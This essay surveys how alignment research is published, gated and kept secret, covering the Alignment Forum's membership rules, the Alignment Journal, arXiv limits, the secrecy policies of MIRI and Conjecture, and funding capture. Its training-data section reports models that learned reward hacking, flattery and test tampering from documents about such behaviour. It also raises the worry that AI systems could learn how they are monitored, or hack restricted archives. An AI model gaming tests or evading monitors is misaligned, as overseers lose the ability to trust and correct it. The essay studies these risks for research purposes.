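Most alignment research appears on sites and in journals that anyone can read. These venues limit who may contribute, mainly to save readers' and reviewers' time. The best known is the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018 after a trial that summer. Its team also runs LessWrong, an open discussion site about rationality and AI. The founders, quoted in the EA Forum's entry on the Alignment Forum, said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly.

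### How the Alignment Forum selects work

The Alignment Forum shares a database with LessWrong, where anyone can register and comment. Everything on the forum also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong posts and comments appear on the forum. Members can post to the forum without review and promote anyone else's work to it from LessWrong, so they also help decide what appears there. The LessWrong team decides whom to invite as members, and a board of representatives from major alignment organisations, with some independent members, oversees major decisions.

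According to the forum's FAQ, it had 50 to 100 members in August 2021. Several hundred researchers had contributed by then, so most contributors weren't members. The forum doesn't appear to have published a newer membership figure, and the number today could be quite different. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, according to the same FAQ. People are usually invited only after several existing members have become excited about their work.

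Non-members can submit work to the AI Alignment Forum for review. In its notice to them, the forum promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation of any rejection. The post or comment goes up on LessWrong immediately, whatever the moderators decide. Rejected authors can still get readers and replies there, so the forum's filter should discourage fewer people than the account rules that Hill and Shaw studied on wikis.

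### The dispute over who could join

A public complaint in 2021 did much to shape the current rules. A doctoral student who worked on interpretability had applied for membership three times without a reply. A co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator, who suggested that they post on LessWrong instead. They posted their review of 70 papers to the forum through the co-author's account, but a software fault then stopped the student from answering comments there. A moderator later declined to admit the student and told the pair that nobody was responsible for adding members at the time.

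The student argued that the forum had in effect been closed to the public for more than six months. It published no acceptance rate and no examples of a record good enough for membership, and because membership depended so heavily on trust, the forum risked looking like an old boys' club. The student also expected academics to think less of the field if they had to post on a site about rationality and hope that someone noticed.

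One of the moderators apologised and explained the system:

- Before the launch, almost every researcher the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the quality of most open forums is so low.
- Members act as curators, so admitting one is more like appointing a journal's editor than accepting a paper.
- The application form only collected information for occasional rounds of invitations, and the team had never meant to answer each one.
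- People who failed a trial membership would be angry, and explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff.

The student was right about how the forum treated applicants. The moderator agreed that the site should have set better expectations, and someone who had helped design the system said it wasn't working. Even a long-standing member hadn't known that comments regularly moved from LessWrong to the forum.

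The evidence for an old boys' club is mixed. The student had a friend among the members and still didn't get in, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism. But a moderator had previously listed the usual ways to become a member as writing good comments, having a name the moderator recognised from alignment work, and attending certain events. Before one such event, that moderator reviewed old applications and approved three or four people, one of whom had to ask why they had been accepted. Event invitations tend to go to people the organisers already know.

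The moderator who answered the complaint also admitted to a possible blind spot about the student's field. Much interpretability research appeared in computer science venues that the moderator followed less closely. A group whose judges know some kinds of work better than others can exclude able people without meaning to favour anyone.

The moderators' best argument was that LessWrong gave outsiders an easier way into the discussion than academic publishing did. A stranger could comment on a post and get an answer the same day, while few journals let readers comment. One participant came to accept this but doubted that academics would agree.

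Their claim that researchers would avoid an open forum is plausible, but it rests on one person's memory of conversations, mostly with people the team already hoped to attract. Even if it is true, it justifies filtering what appears on the forum, not ignoring applications. The comparison with editors justifies a high standard for people who can promote others' work, but not for people who only want to post. The forum could grant the two permissions separately and lose little, since the moderator said that a few members did almost all the promoting.

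Neither side knew how many good contributors the forum was missing. Vetting tests tend to hide this kind of error, but a researcher could look for it here because posts that never reach the Alignment Forum stay on LessWrong. The researcher could check which of those posts turned out to be useful.

The complaint did some good. During the discussion, the moderator outlined a review queue with a three-day limit, and the student argued that even a one-sentence reason would be better than none. The forum now promises both in its notice. Full membership remains much harder to understand from outside. The moderators could publish the number of invitations each year, with a few examples of the records behind them, with very little effort.

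### EleutherAI's open chat channels

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only through a restricted online service. The group runs its projects in public channels, where anyone can join, read the discussion while the work is unfinished, and offer to help. Readers of the Alignment Forum usually see only the result.

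EleutherAI's output is evidence against the worry that open groups attract only talk. Its early work included the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models, and the models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. It also maintains a widely used program for testing language models. The group became a non-profit with paid staff in 2023.

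Anyone can join the group, but it asks beginners to learn the basics elsewhere and encourages newcomers to read along for a while before they take on a task. It judges people by how useful their work is, so someone who writes working code can become part of a project without a degree or a recommendation. People who contribute nothing take up little of anyone's time. Open entry works best for jobs that others can check quickly, such as cleaning data or fixing a program. A new argument about why models might deceive people takes longer to judge, which is one reason the Alignment Forum needs more of a filter.

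EleutherAI's success also depended on its unusually capable founders and on a few outside companies that donated the computing power for its largest models. An open entry rule can't supply either of these, and many other open chat groups have probably produced no notable work.

The main weakness of working in public channels is that the group cannot reconsider whether to share a dangerous finding, because everyone present has already read it. The group's models also raised the dual-use question, since they were available both to safety researchers outside the large companies and to everyone else. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, went on to run Conjecture, whose internal policy tries to limit who hears of hazardous findings.

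### Choosing who gets computing power

A computing cluster can serve only a limited number of people, unlike a chat channel. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes a free service that the US non-profit set up because many researchers outside industry couldn't afford to do advanced safety work. The cluster has 256 A100 processors, which are widely used to train AI models, and a team that helps users.

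The cluster supplies about 43,000 processor-hours a week. If a typical project needed eight processors at a time, only 32 projects could run at once. The Center therefore has to choose among projects even if every applicant is honest and able. It prefers work on machine learning safety and asks anyone who wants to study something else to justify it.

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety's form for new users, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed. It said that the application was "primarily for professors" because capacity was limited, though others had been free to apply. Choosing this way takes little work, because a professor's position is easy to verify and one approval can serve several students the professor supervises.

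It is also a poor measure of need. Many professors can use a university's cluster, while an independent researcher may have no alternative, so the rule favours people for whom the free processors make less difference. The Center could keep most of the cluster for established groups and set aside a small part for trials. Even 1% would provide 430 processor-hours a week, enough for several newcomers to run small experiments and show whether they deserved more. Such a grant would end naturally, unlike a trial membership of a forum, so people would have less reason to resent losing it.

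### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026 the field got a journal, something the Alignment Forum's founders had decided against. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) argued in *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* that neither forums nor existing academic venues served theoretical alignment research well. Machine learning conferences favour papers that improve benchmark scores, and their reviewers are often rushed. Forums are fast, but an expert may never read a post carefully, and universities give little credit for reviewing posts.

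The journal's answer is to pay reviewers. The Alignment Journal published a possible scale in April:

| Part of the fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic payment | $100, plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | Doubles the basic payment |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the public summary | $300 |

A sound review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The scale sensibly rewards quality more than speed, since excellence adds $500 for that paper and each week saved adds only $100. The journal expected to spend about $3,000 a paper. In club theory terms, the journal is buying more reviewing capacity instead of limiting the number of authors.

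The organisers had already tried a smaller version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of money, because reviewers also had conference deadlines to meet and the organisers hadn't yet paid them or asked what they thought. Some experts can't accept payment, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. The journal plans to let them direct the fee to a charity.

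Reviewers remain anonymous while they assess a paper. If the journal accepts it, one reviewer writes a summary for readers of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, and the journal normally names the reviewers, which gives them public credit for careful work. Reviewers who recommend rejection stay anonymous if the paper is rejected, and the journal admits that they could still unfairly get a good paper rejected.

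The journal's reviewing pool is unusually open. Once a paper passes an editor's first check, the journal lists it publicly and anyone can volunteer to review it. Editors then choose among the volunteers by expertise. This helps capable reviewers the editors don't know, whom the Alignment Forum could easily fail to invite. The public list also lets outsiders see which papers entered review but were never published, which some authors may dislike.

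#### What the journal accepts

According to the Alignment Journal's account of its organisation, a paper's main claim should still matter if every model, dataset and benchmark in it disappeared. A theorem or a precise conceptual argument would qualify. Editors will normally reject benchmark papers, tests of a model's abilities that add no theory, and essays that propose a research agenda without a strong technical contribution. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading AI systems, but are unlikely for now to consider work on governance or security engineering.

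This fills a gap, but it doesn't do much for independent checking, which Navaie found missing from a small sample of alignment papers. In March the organisers said they didn't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, though the later rules welcome refutations of published results. A researcher who shows that a famous result is wrong may therefore have a place to publish, while one who repeats the experiment and confirms it probably won't. If other venues did the same, researchers would learn which claims had failed but have few ways to tell which of the others had been checked.

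#### Who runs it and who pays

Eight senior editors control scholarly decisions and appoint and remove senior editors. They decide policy by consensus until the journal adopts a formal system of governance. Two managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, run its operations. Seven advisers give guidance but don't handle papers, and an adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors. The Alignment Forum had no comparable structure when the student's applications went unanswered.

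The ombudsman is useful only if independent of the dispute. According to the journal's biographies, three of the seven advisers work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, as does at least one senior editor. This is hard to avoid in a field where companies employ so many of the experts, and none of these people can decide policy alone. Still, a complaint that an editor was too lenient with one of those companies should go to an adviser with no connection to it.

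The journal is part of a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence and expects to become independent later. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research, where Riedel works, provides in-kind support.

A commenter on the March announcement asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making certain kinds of research more prestigious. One of the organisers replied that the risk of bias, and of appearing biased, was "more than it's worth". Accepting such money would at least require a disclosure on every paper by the company's employees, along with rules to keep the editor and reviewers impartial. The organiser was more open to personal donations from current or former employees, and hoped for a broad range of funders.

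This is a good position, but it was stated in a discussion comment and isn't binding. It also leaves a large loophole, since an employee's wealth may depend on the company's share price as much as the company's own budget does. The journal already had its first year's funding when it took this position. A written policy would be more reassuring because it would still apply when money was short.

#### Progress since March

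The Alignment Journal's organisers had hoped to take their first submissions in April at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors, then opened submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. That month the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Finding willing experts may be harder than paying them, though it is far too early to call this a failure.

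The venues differ most in how they divide the four layers of access:

| | Read | Contribute | Govern | Use of restricted resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Anyone | Members directly, others after review | Members promote work, and the LessWrong team chooses members | None |
| EleutherAI | Anyone, including unfinished work in public channels | Anyone who can help with a project | The non-profit and project leaders | Computing power goes to selected projects |
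| Center for AI Safety's cluster | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | The Center | Approved projects, mainly led by professors |
| Alignment Journal | Anyone | Anyone may submit or volunteer to review, and editors select | Senior editors | None |

### AI-written work and AI participants

All these arrangements depend on writing taking longer than reading. In 2021 the Alignment Forum's moderator received one or two requests a month to decide whether to promote a post, and thought ten times as many would be manageable. One person with an AI system could now produce ten or twenty plausible posts in an afternoon.

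LessWrong responded in March 2025 with a policy of judging AI-assisted writing by how much work a person has put into it. As a rough guide, people who write with AI should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. They should leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The policy made only a narrow exception for autonomous AI agents with something important to report. Moderators can't measure how long an author spent, but they can ask the author to explain a claim. Because AI style is easier to spot than a lack of understanding, moderators may flag an honest researcher who writes English poorly and miss a careless one who edits well.

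The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI freely if they take responsibility for the result. It may also buy specialised AI reports on papers, at $30 to $50 each, but would probably withhold them until the human reviewers had written their own, so that one report didn't shape everyone's opinion. Riedel expected editors to be able to reject poor submissions by hand at first, and left open how soon they would need automated help. A commenter proposed that authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers judged the paper to be slop. One of the organisers liked the idea but feared that universities' finance offices would object. The organisers also pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fee and hasn't been overwhelmed, apparently because its editors reject enough papers before review.

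AI systems might eventually serve on review panels. One paper on the journal's list studies a related problem, in which a panel of AI reviewers votes on whether another AI agent may take an action. It proves that the panel can protect a person's interests even if no single reviewer shares them, as long as the reviewers' combined interests cover that person's. If the reviewers vote strategically, requiring unanimous approval can remain safe where a more permissive rule fails. The result concerns actions, not papers, but it suggests that a blind spot shared by all of a venue's AI reviewers is a bigger concern than flaws in any one of them.

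#### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv lets authors use AI as a research tool. Boboris calls the monthly limit on submissions, in force since 1 October 2026, a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that a limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, also remains. Submissions in arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. Moderators complained of thin papers, and of "salami" papers that slice one piece of research into several.

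A limit on submissions discourages authors from slicing their work into many small papers, since someone who can send only two has a reason to make each one substantial. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every coauthor. The physics and open-publishing blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A lone alignment researcher can't do that, so the rule is strictest for people without a team. Avasthi argues that such people can now go from a question to a result in days while still choosing the questions and judging the answers themselves.

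Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. The limit may still have had an effect. October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, compared with growth of almost 3% a month over the previous two years. However, one month is too short to separate a real slowdown from ordinary variation.

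arXiv has also tried to punish bad submissions directly. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) describes doubts about its plan to ban authors for faulty AI-generated material. One critic welcomed the aim but questioned whether staff could find falsified or nonsensical papers on such a scale. A limit is easier to enforce because software only has to count.

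#### Rules that exclude a kind of paper

Other restrictions apply to a subject or type of paper, regardless of who wrote it. SocArXiv, a social science archive, stopped taking new papers about AI in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause lasted about three months and gave the moderators relief and time to write a policy. They still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. The pause probably worked as intended, but it turned away careful authors as well as careless ones, and an archive that paused for longer could shut out much of the alignment field.

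arXiv's rule for computer science affects alignment more. Since late 2025, authors of review articles and position papers have had to get them through peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reports arXiv's explanation that these were never officially accepted types of paper, and that moderators had merely allowed them at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are exempt.

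The rule is a reasonable response to large numbers of AI-written literature reviews, but alignment researchers often introduce new ideas in essays that report no experiment. The Alignment Journal normally requires a public preprint before it will consider a paper, except for types of paper that the usual archive refuses. It also rejects most research-agenda essays and any survey without deep synthesis. Someone with an original but untested idea about alignment may therefore be able to post it only on LessWrong, where Alignment Forum members might notice it.

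## Secrecy policies inside alignment organisations

Some alignment groups have kept most of their research off forums and out of journals. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit and one of the first organisations to work on alignment, announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It called this research "nondisclosed-by-default". Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

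### MIRI's case for secrecy

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it would mean to aim a powerful AI system at a chosen goal, and it couldn't predict what else the answers might make possible. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) illustrates this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest and smallest values a calculation could have, which makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a photograph of a cat, but it was central to discovering methods that can. Results like interval arithmetic should be available to everyone, but publishing results like probability theory might speed up dangerous AI, and it could take years to find out which kind MIRI had.

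MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Many of them avoided ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, and MIRI suspected that these included some of the deep ideas it was looking for. Researchers said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy was partly meant to make MIRI more open internally, by letting researchers tell colleagues about an idea immediately and judge its dangers later, before outsiders heard of it. The evidence for this benefit is thin. It consists of researchers' self-reports, and MIRI later acknowledged that much of the energy at retreats comes from novelty and a fixed end date.

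MIRI also did not think outsiders would lose much from its secrecy, because its ideas were half-formed and took a long time to explain. It compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations.

MIRI expected substantial costs:

- It would have fewer chances to try out new researchers and would find it harder to attract them.
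- Other alignment researchers would progress more slowly without its insights.
- Visitors and outside experts would give it less feedback.
- Donors would have less work to judge it by.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction.

It planned to work hard on the recruitment problem, wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected to face the remaining drawbacks in full. It still predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

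### What came of it

In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that the most exciting part of the organisation's private research had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in this work to make it their main focus, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, taken on too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory. MIRI repeated the assessment in a 2024 strategy update.

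Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the project's failure. The project sought an alternative to the standard way of training AI systems, and it might well have failed in public too. But the outcome does not support the prediction of faster progress. The fear about donors looks exaggerated, since MIRI had received about $6.4 million in 2020 by December and felt able to skip its winter fundraiser.

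The lost feedback and the loss to other researchers are harder to measure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, complains that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. MIRI published some theoretical work in 2020 but warned that it was unrepresentative of the rest. Failed methods are usually safer to publish than ones that work, and describing them could save other researchers years, so the end of a project is a good time to reconsider secrecy. MIRI had some reason to hesitate, because several of its staff still hoped to rescue the theory.

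Secrecy can also spread inside an organisation. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, by a former MIRI researcher, says that in 2017, before the formal policy, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, in case an answer revealed that a secret one existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could introduce people working on similar things. In the discussion of *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the same person doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but admitted that disillusionment might have affected this judgement. One of MIRI's leaders replied that many of the former researcher's claims seemed rooted in truth but "weirdly distorted". If the account of the rule is right, the rule hindered the free internal discussion that MIRI later gave as a reason for secrecy.

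### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture published its own policy in July 2022, partly so that other organisations could adopt similar rules and trust one another with secrets. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of very capable AI. Every project has one of three labels:

| Label | Who may know | How someone new gets access | Who must agree to relax the label |
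|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Members can object, and a coordinator has the final word | Every member, including the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research | A member checks that the person's group has access, explains the limits and tells colleagues | Every member, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Anyone may share it, with some discretion | Nobody |

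When a project starts, its leader and the coordinator discuss what it covers, who already knows about it and who needs to. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify refusing. A new project is secret by default if it could conceivably improve AI capabilities.

Each secret or private project needs an access document, which lists the people or groups who know about it and anything they may tell others. Before sharing a secret with someone new, a member talks to the project leader and then tells everyone on the list. If someone objects, Leahy decides, and Leahy can also veto a person whom everyone else has approved. Members share secrets by word of mouth where possible, because a shared document can preserve text that its writer thought they had deleted.

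Conjecture justifies these limits with a version of the leak formula. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. An employee who leaks on purpose loses their job, and Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in a named line of succession decides. Conjecture promises leniency for honest mistakes, which gives people a reason to report them quickly.

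The access document is the best part of the system, because a group can't estimate its risk of a leak without knowing how many people hold the secret. Leahy's role is the weakest part. In the discussion of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, one reader warned that a busy coordinator would delay every project that needed an answer. The reader also thought Leahy would struggle to plan strategy alone and suggested that a second person know all the secrets. Consulting outsiders could take months, so the reader proposed asking them to commit to replying within a month.

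Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because all of them must agree. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, a group of three will relax the label 86% of the time, a group of ten 60% and a group of thirty 21%. This is backwards, because a secret known to thirty people is already less secure than one known to three.

The rules can also give the company an advantage over outsiders. In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee meets someone with an idea related to a secret project. The employee may find out how far the other person has got but can't say anything about the project. This secrecy may be necessary when the idea is dangerous, but the outsider could spend months repeating work Conjecture has already done.

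### What counts as hazardous?

A more basic objection was that Conjecture had not explained how to recognise hazardous information, only how to handle it. Conjecture gave five examples, all about training AI systems faster: code, a new technique, a theory that leads to one, the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique, and the fact that it was interested in one. For anything else, project leaders and the coordinator had to use their own judgement. Defaulting to secrecy doesn't help much, because almost any insight into how a model works could conceivably improve it.

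One alignment researcher wanted to go further and keep nearly all ideas about AI among trusted colleagues. The researcher argued that people should publish an idea only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and that few ideas do. Critics replied that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are hard to come up with, and that companies ignore most of the ideas they hear because they have too many to try and don't know which ones work. Critics also argued that people who are afraid to think about capabilities get worse at thinking about alignment.

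If the critics are right, an idea becomes much more dangerous once someone has tested it. The lone researcher whose small model beat a commercial one therefore has good reason to be careful, much more than someone with an untested hunch. A policy based on this difference would be easier to apply than Conjecture's, because members usually know whether they have run an experiment. It would need an exception for ideas that are obviously dangerous even before testing. It may also be too relaxed now that AI agents can test many ideas cheaply, which makes untested ideas more useful to companies.

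### Sharing secrets between organisations

Internal policies do little for researchers who don't belong to an organisation, or whose organisation isn't interested in their findings. In September 2022 an independent researcher proposed a private platform for work that wasn't clearly safe to publish, with three example users:

- The lone researcher with the powerful training method has no trusted contacts to tell about it.
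- Another independent researcher wants to start a project that touches on little-known capabilities research. Asking in public whether anyone has tried it would draw attention to that research, but not asking risks repeating someone's unpublished work.
- An employee of a large technology company learns of an internal result that could help alignment. The company won't pursue it because it doesn't make products more capable, and won't release it because it might reveal future products.

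The platform would restrict who could read each item, and not only by seniority, since companies wouldn't want their competitors' staff to see everything. But people can't ask for work they don't know exists, so someone with wide access would have to read what came in, notice when two members should talk and introduce them without giving too much away.

The proposer later reported asking about a dozen people in the field. They generally thought the platform might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. None was eager to do the connecting. The few people who knew enough and were trusted enough to do it were usually busy with other work, and paying them to coordinate would take them away from research. The proposer also expected large organisations to share nothing on the platform that they wouldn't publish openly, and concluded that the design didn't fill the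 gap well. A dozen is a small sample, but the platform couldn't run without a few enthusiasts.

Another researcher suggested a single shared space instead, like a company's internal chat and files, run by one or more alignment organisations. Members would sign agreements on secrecy, competition and publication, and could then see everything, so nobody would have to connect them. The researcher argued that the field had a collective problem even if individuals didn't feel it, and couldn't imagine the space going unused when three people had been frustrated enough to write about the problem. The original proposer agreed that the problem was collective and that a better design probably existed, but still expected the first platform to fail for lack of organisers.

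The shared space is simpler, but it would leak more. Suppose 100 people join and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking what they know. If everyone can read everything, each secret has a 63% chance of leaking within a year. If the members work in ten separate groups of ten, and five connectors can see everything, only 15 people know each secret and the chance falls to 14%. The shared space therefore suits mildly hazardous discussion, as its proposer intended, but not the lone researcher's method. It might also struggle to attract members, since academics need to publish. The linux-distros list avoids this problem because its members need each secret to protect their own users, which is a clearer reason to take part than either proposal offered.

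### Keeping research out of AI training data

In the discussion of the private platform, one participant worried that future AI models, which developers train on text from across the internet, could learn from published research how people plan to inspect, test and contain them. The participant suggested an encrypted or even a paper library. Removing a post later might not be enough, because copies and discussions of it would remain elsewhere. The platform's proposer agreed that it was worth keeping sensitive material off pages that are easy to collect automatically, but didn't want to make the system much harder to use. An AI system able to exploit such research might also be able to trick or hack its way into the library.

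Evidence since 2025 suggests that training models on text about AI affects their behaviour. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on invented documents that discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. The models flattered users more and occasionally tampered with the tests in coding tasks, although further standard training removed the most serious behaviour.

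In May 2025 Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company that its researchers had invented for an earlier experiment on deceptive behaviour. The effect was unplanned and came from transcripts of the published experiment that had ended up in the training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this more directly by training fairly small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving ones raised it. Removing text about AI also helped, but less than adding the good examples. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

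In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to hide specific knowledge from models by filtering text related to biological weapons out of their training data. The resulting models resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training on the subject. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their input, such as in results from a search tool.

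Filtering training data is a reasonable way to stop stories of deceptive AI from shaping a model's behaviour, but a poor way to hide a monitoring system from an AI agent that can search the web. Researchers should keep the details of tests and monitors that are in use off the public internet. In most other work, they can include a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find a document and leave it out of training while people can still read it. This works only if developers check for the code and copies of the document preserve it. Models would also know less about alignment, which is a drawback now that AI agents do some of the research, but users can give the agents relevant papers when needed.

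### Navaie's code for alignment research

Navaie published a code of research practice in July 2026 that reverses MIRI's default. Under the code, researchers release their code, data and methods unless they can justify holding something back. There are four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, and a group can meet the transparency requirement at any of them. For example, it could give a model's weights only to vetted people who want to repeat the experiment. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug.

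| | MIRI (2018) | Conjecture (2022) | Navaie (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for new work | Private | Secret, if it could conceivably improve capabilities | Public |
| What needs justifying | Releasing it | Refusing a request for secrecy | Withholding it |
| Who decides | MIRI | Project members and a coordinator, plus outsiders before publication | A committee with an outside expert |
| Public record of each secret | Not required | Not required | Required |

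The committee's written case would fill much of the gap in Conjecture's policy, because it has to describe who could misuse the material and how much harm they could do. Omitting any part of the case is a reason to refuse the restriction. The requirements become stricter as the stakes rise. For claims that someone will use to justify releasing an AI system, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments. Anyone can challenge a committee that isn't independent enough or a restriction that has outlasted its review date.

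The code makes a worrying concession by letting a company's internal safety team take the outside expert's place if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures still require a named outside reviewer, but a company could restrict more ordinary research with less outside scrutiny. Navaie doubts that companies will adopt the code on their own, because the checks would slow them down while their competitors moved ahead, and suggests that journals and funders require the checks.

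Navaie's argument for more outside checking is based partly on a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about RLHF, three about safety testing, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Openness about methods and materials | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
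| Complete reporting of results | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is small, and they do not account for possible mistakes in the coding, which Navaie did alone. In a separate trial of the code's scoring system, a second coder agreed with the first on 83% of 24 scores, but these came from only three papers. Navaie describes the code as a proposal and "not a validated intervention".

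The verification measure is also weak because it counted only checks that the paper itself cited. Other researchers usually replicate a result after publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. The pilot is therefore better evidence that authors rarely get outside checks before they publish than that nobody checks the work at all. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder from outside, which would be more informative if the coders also searched for later replications.

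## Funding, company-controlled access and capture in alignment research

Navaie's code relies on outside experts who can see a company's evidence and are free to criticise it. Alignment research has few such experts, because many researchers outside the AI companies still depend on the companies' models, on donors with a stake in AI, or on colleagues who work at the companies. Any of these ties could lead to capture.

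### Three routes to capture

Funding can lead to capture if a funder rewards convenient conclusions, or if researchers avoid inconvenient ones because they expect to lose their funding otherwise. So can a company's control over who may study its systems and what they may publish. Capture can also happen without funding or access being involved, because people who train together, hire one another and review one another's papers can stop noticing objections that an outsider would raise.

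| Route | Sign of risk | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One donor or industry supplies most of a group's budget | The group's conclusions change with its funding, or a funder blocks a result |
| Access | A company can refuse or withdraw permission | Critics lose access, or the company removes unfavourable findings and leaves equally sensitive favourable ones |
| Closed circle | Members mostly hire, cite and write with one another | Reviewers reject outsiders' work but accept members' work of the same quality |

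Evidence of capture is hard to get. A researcher who drops a project for fear of losing a grant leaves no rejected paper, and usually only the company and the evaluator know what a redaction covers. The small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that capture is rare.

### How concentrated the funding is

McAleese (2023) added up published grants in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent about $336 million on AI safety over its history, including about $46 million in 2023, and was probably the field's largest funder. Grant lists leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and the total depends on which grants count as safety work.

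The figures are also old. Judging by Chen's more recent list of funders, the field may depend less on one foundation than it did. But more donors don't necessarily make it more independent. If five donors each supply a fifth of a group's budget and all five hold shares in AI companies, a finding that threatened those companies could upset all of them at once.

A field-wide funding total also reveals little about any one group. A collective that gets 80% of its money from one donor is vulnerable even in a field with hundreds of donors. To judge the risk, an outsider would need to know each group's largest funder, that funder's share of the budget, and how long the group could operate without that funder.

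### What co-authorship can show

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. Safety researchers mostly study the risks of very capable systems, such as deception and loss of control, while ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two.

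Whether 80% is high depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. If researchers chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one community when the two were equally large, and 82% would when one contained nine-tenths of the researchers. The concentration of links may partly reflect a few papers with very long author lists, because a paper by ten safety researchers and ten ethics researchers connects 100 pairs across the divide, while a paper by one of each connects one. Data from conference papers also exclude work that appears only on forums or in journals.

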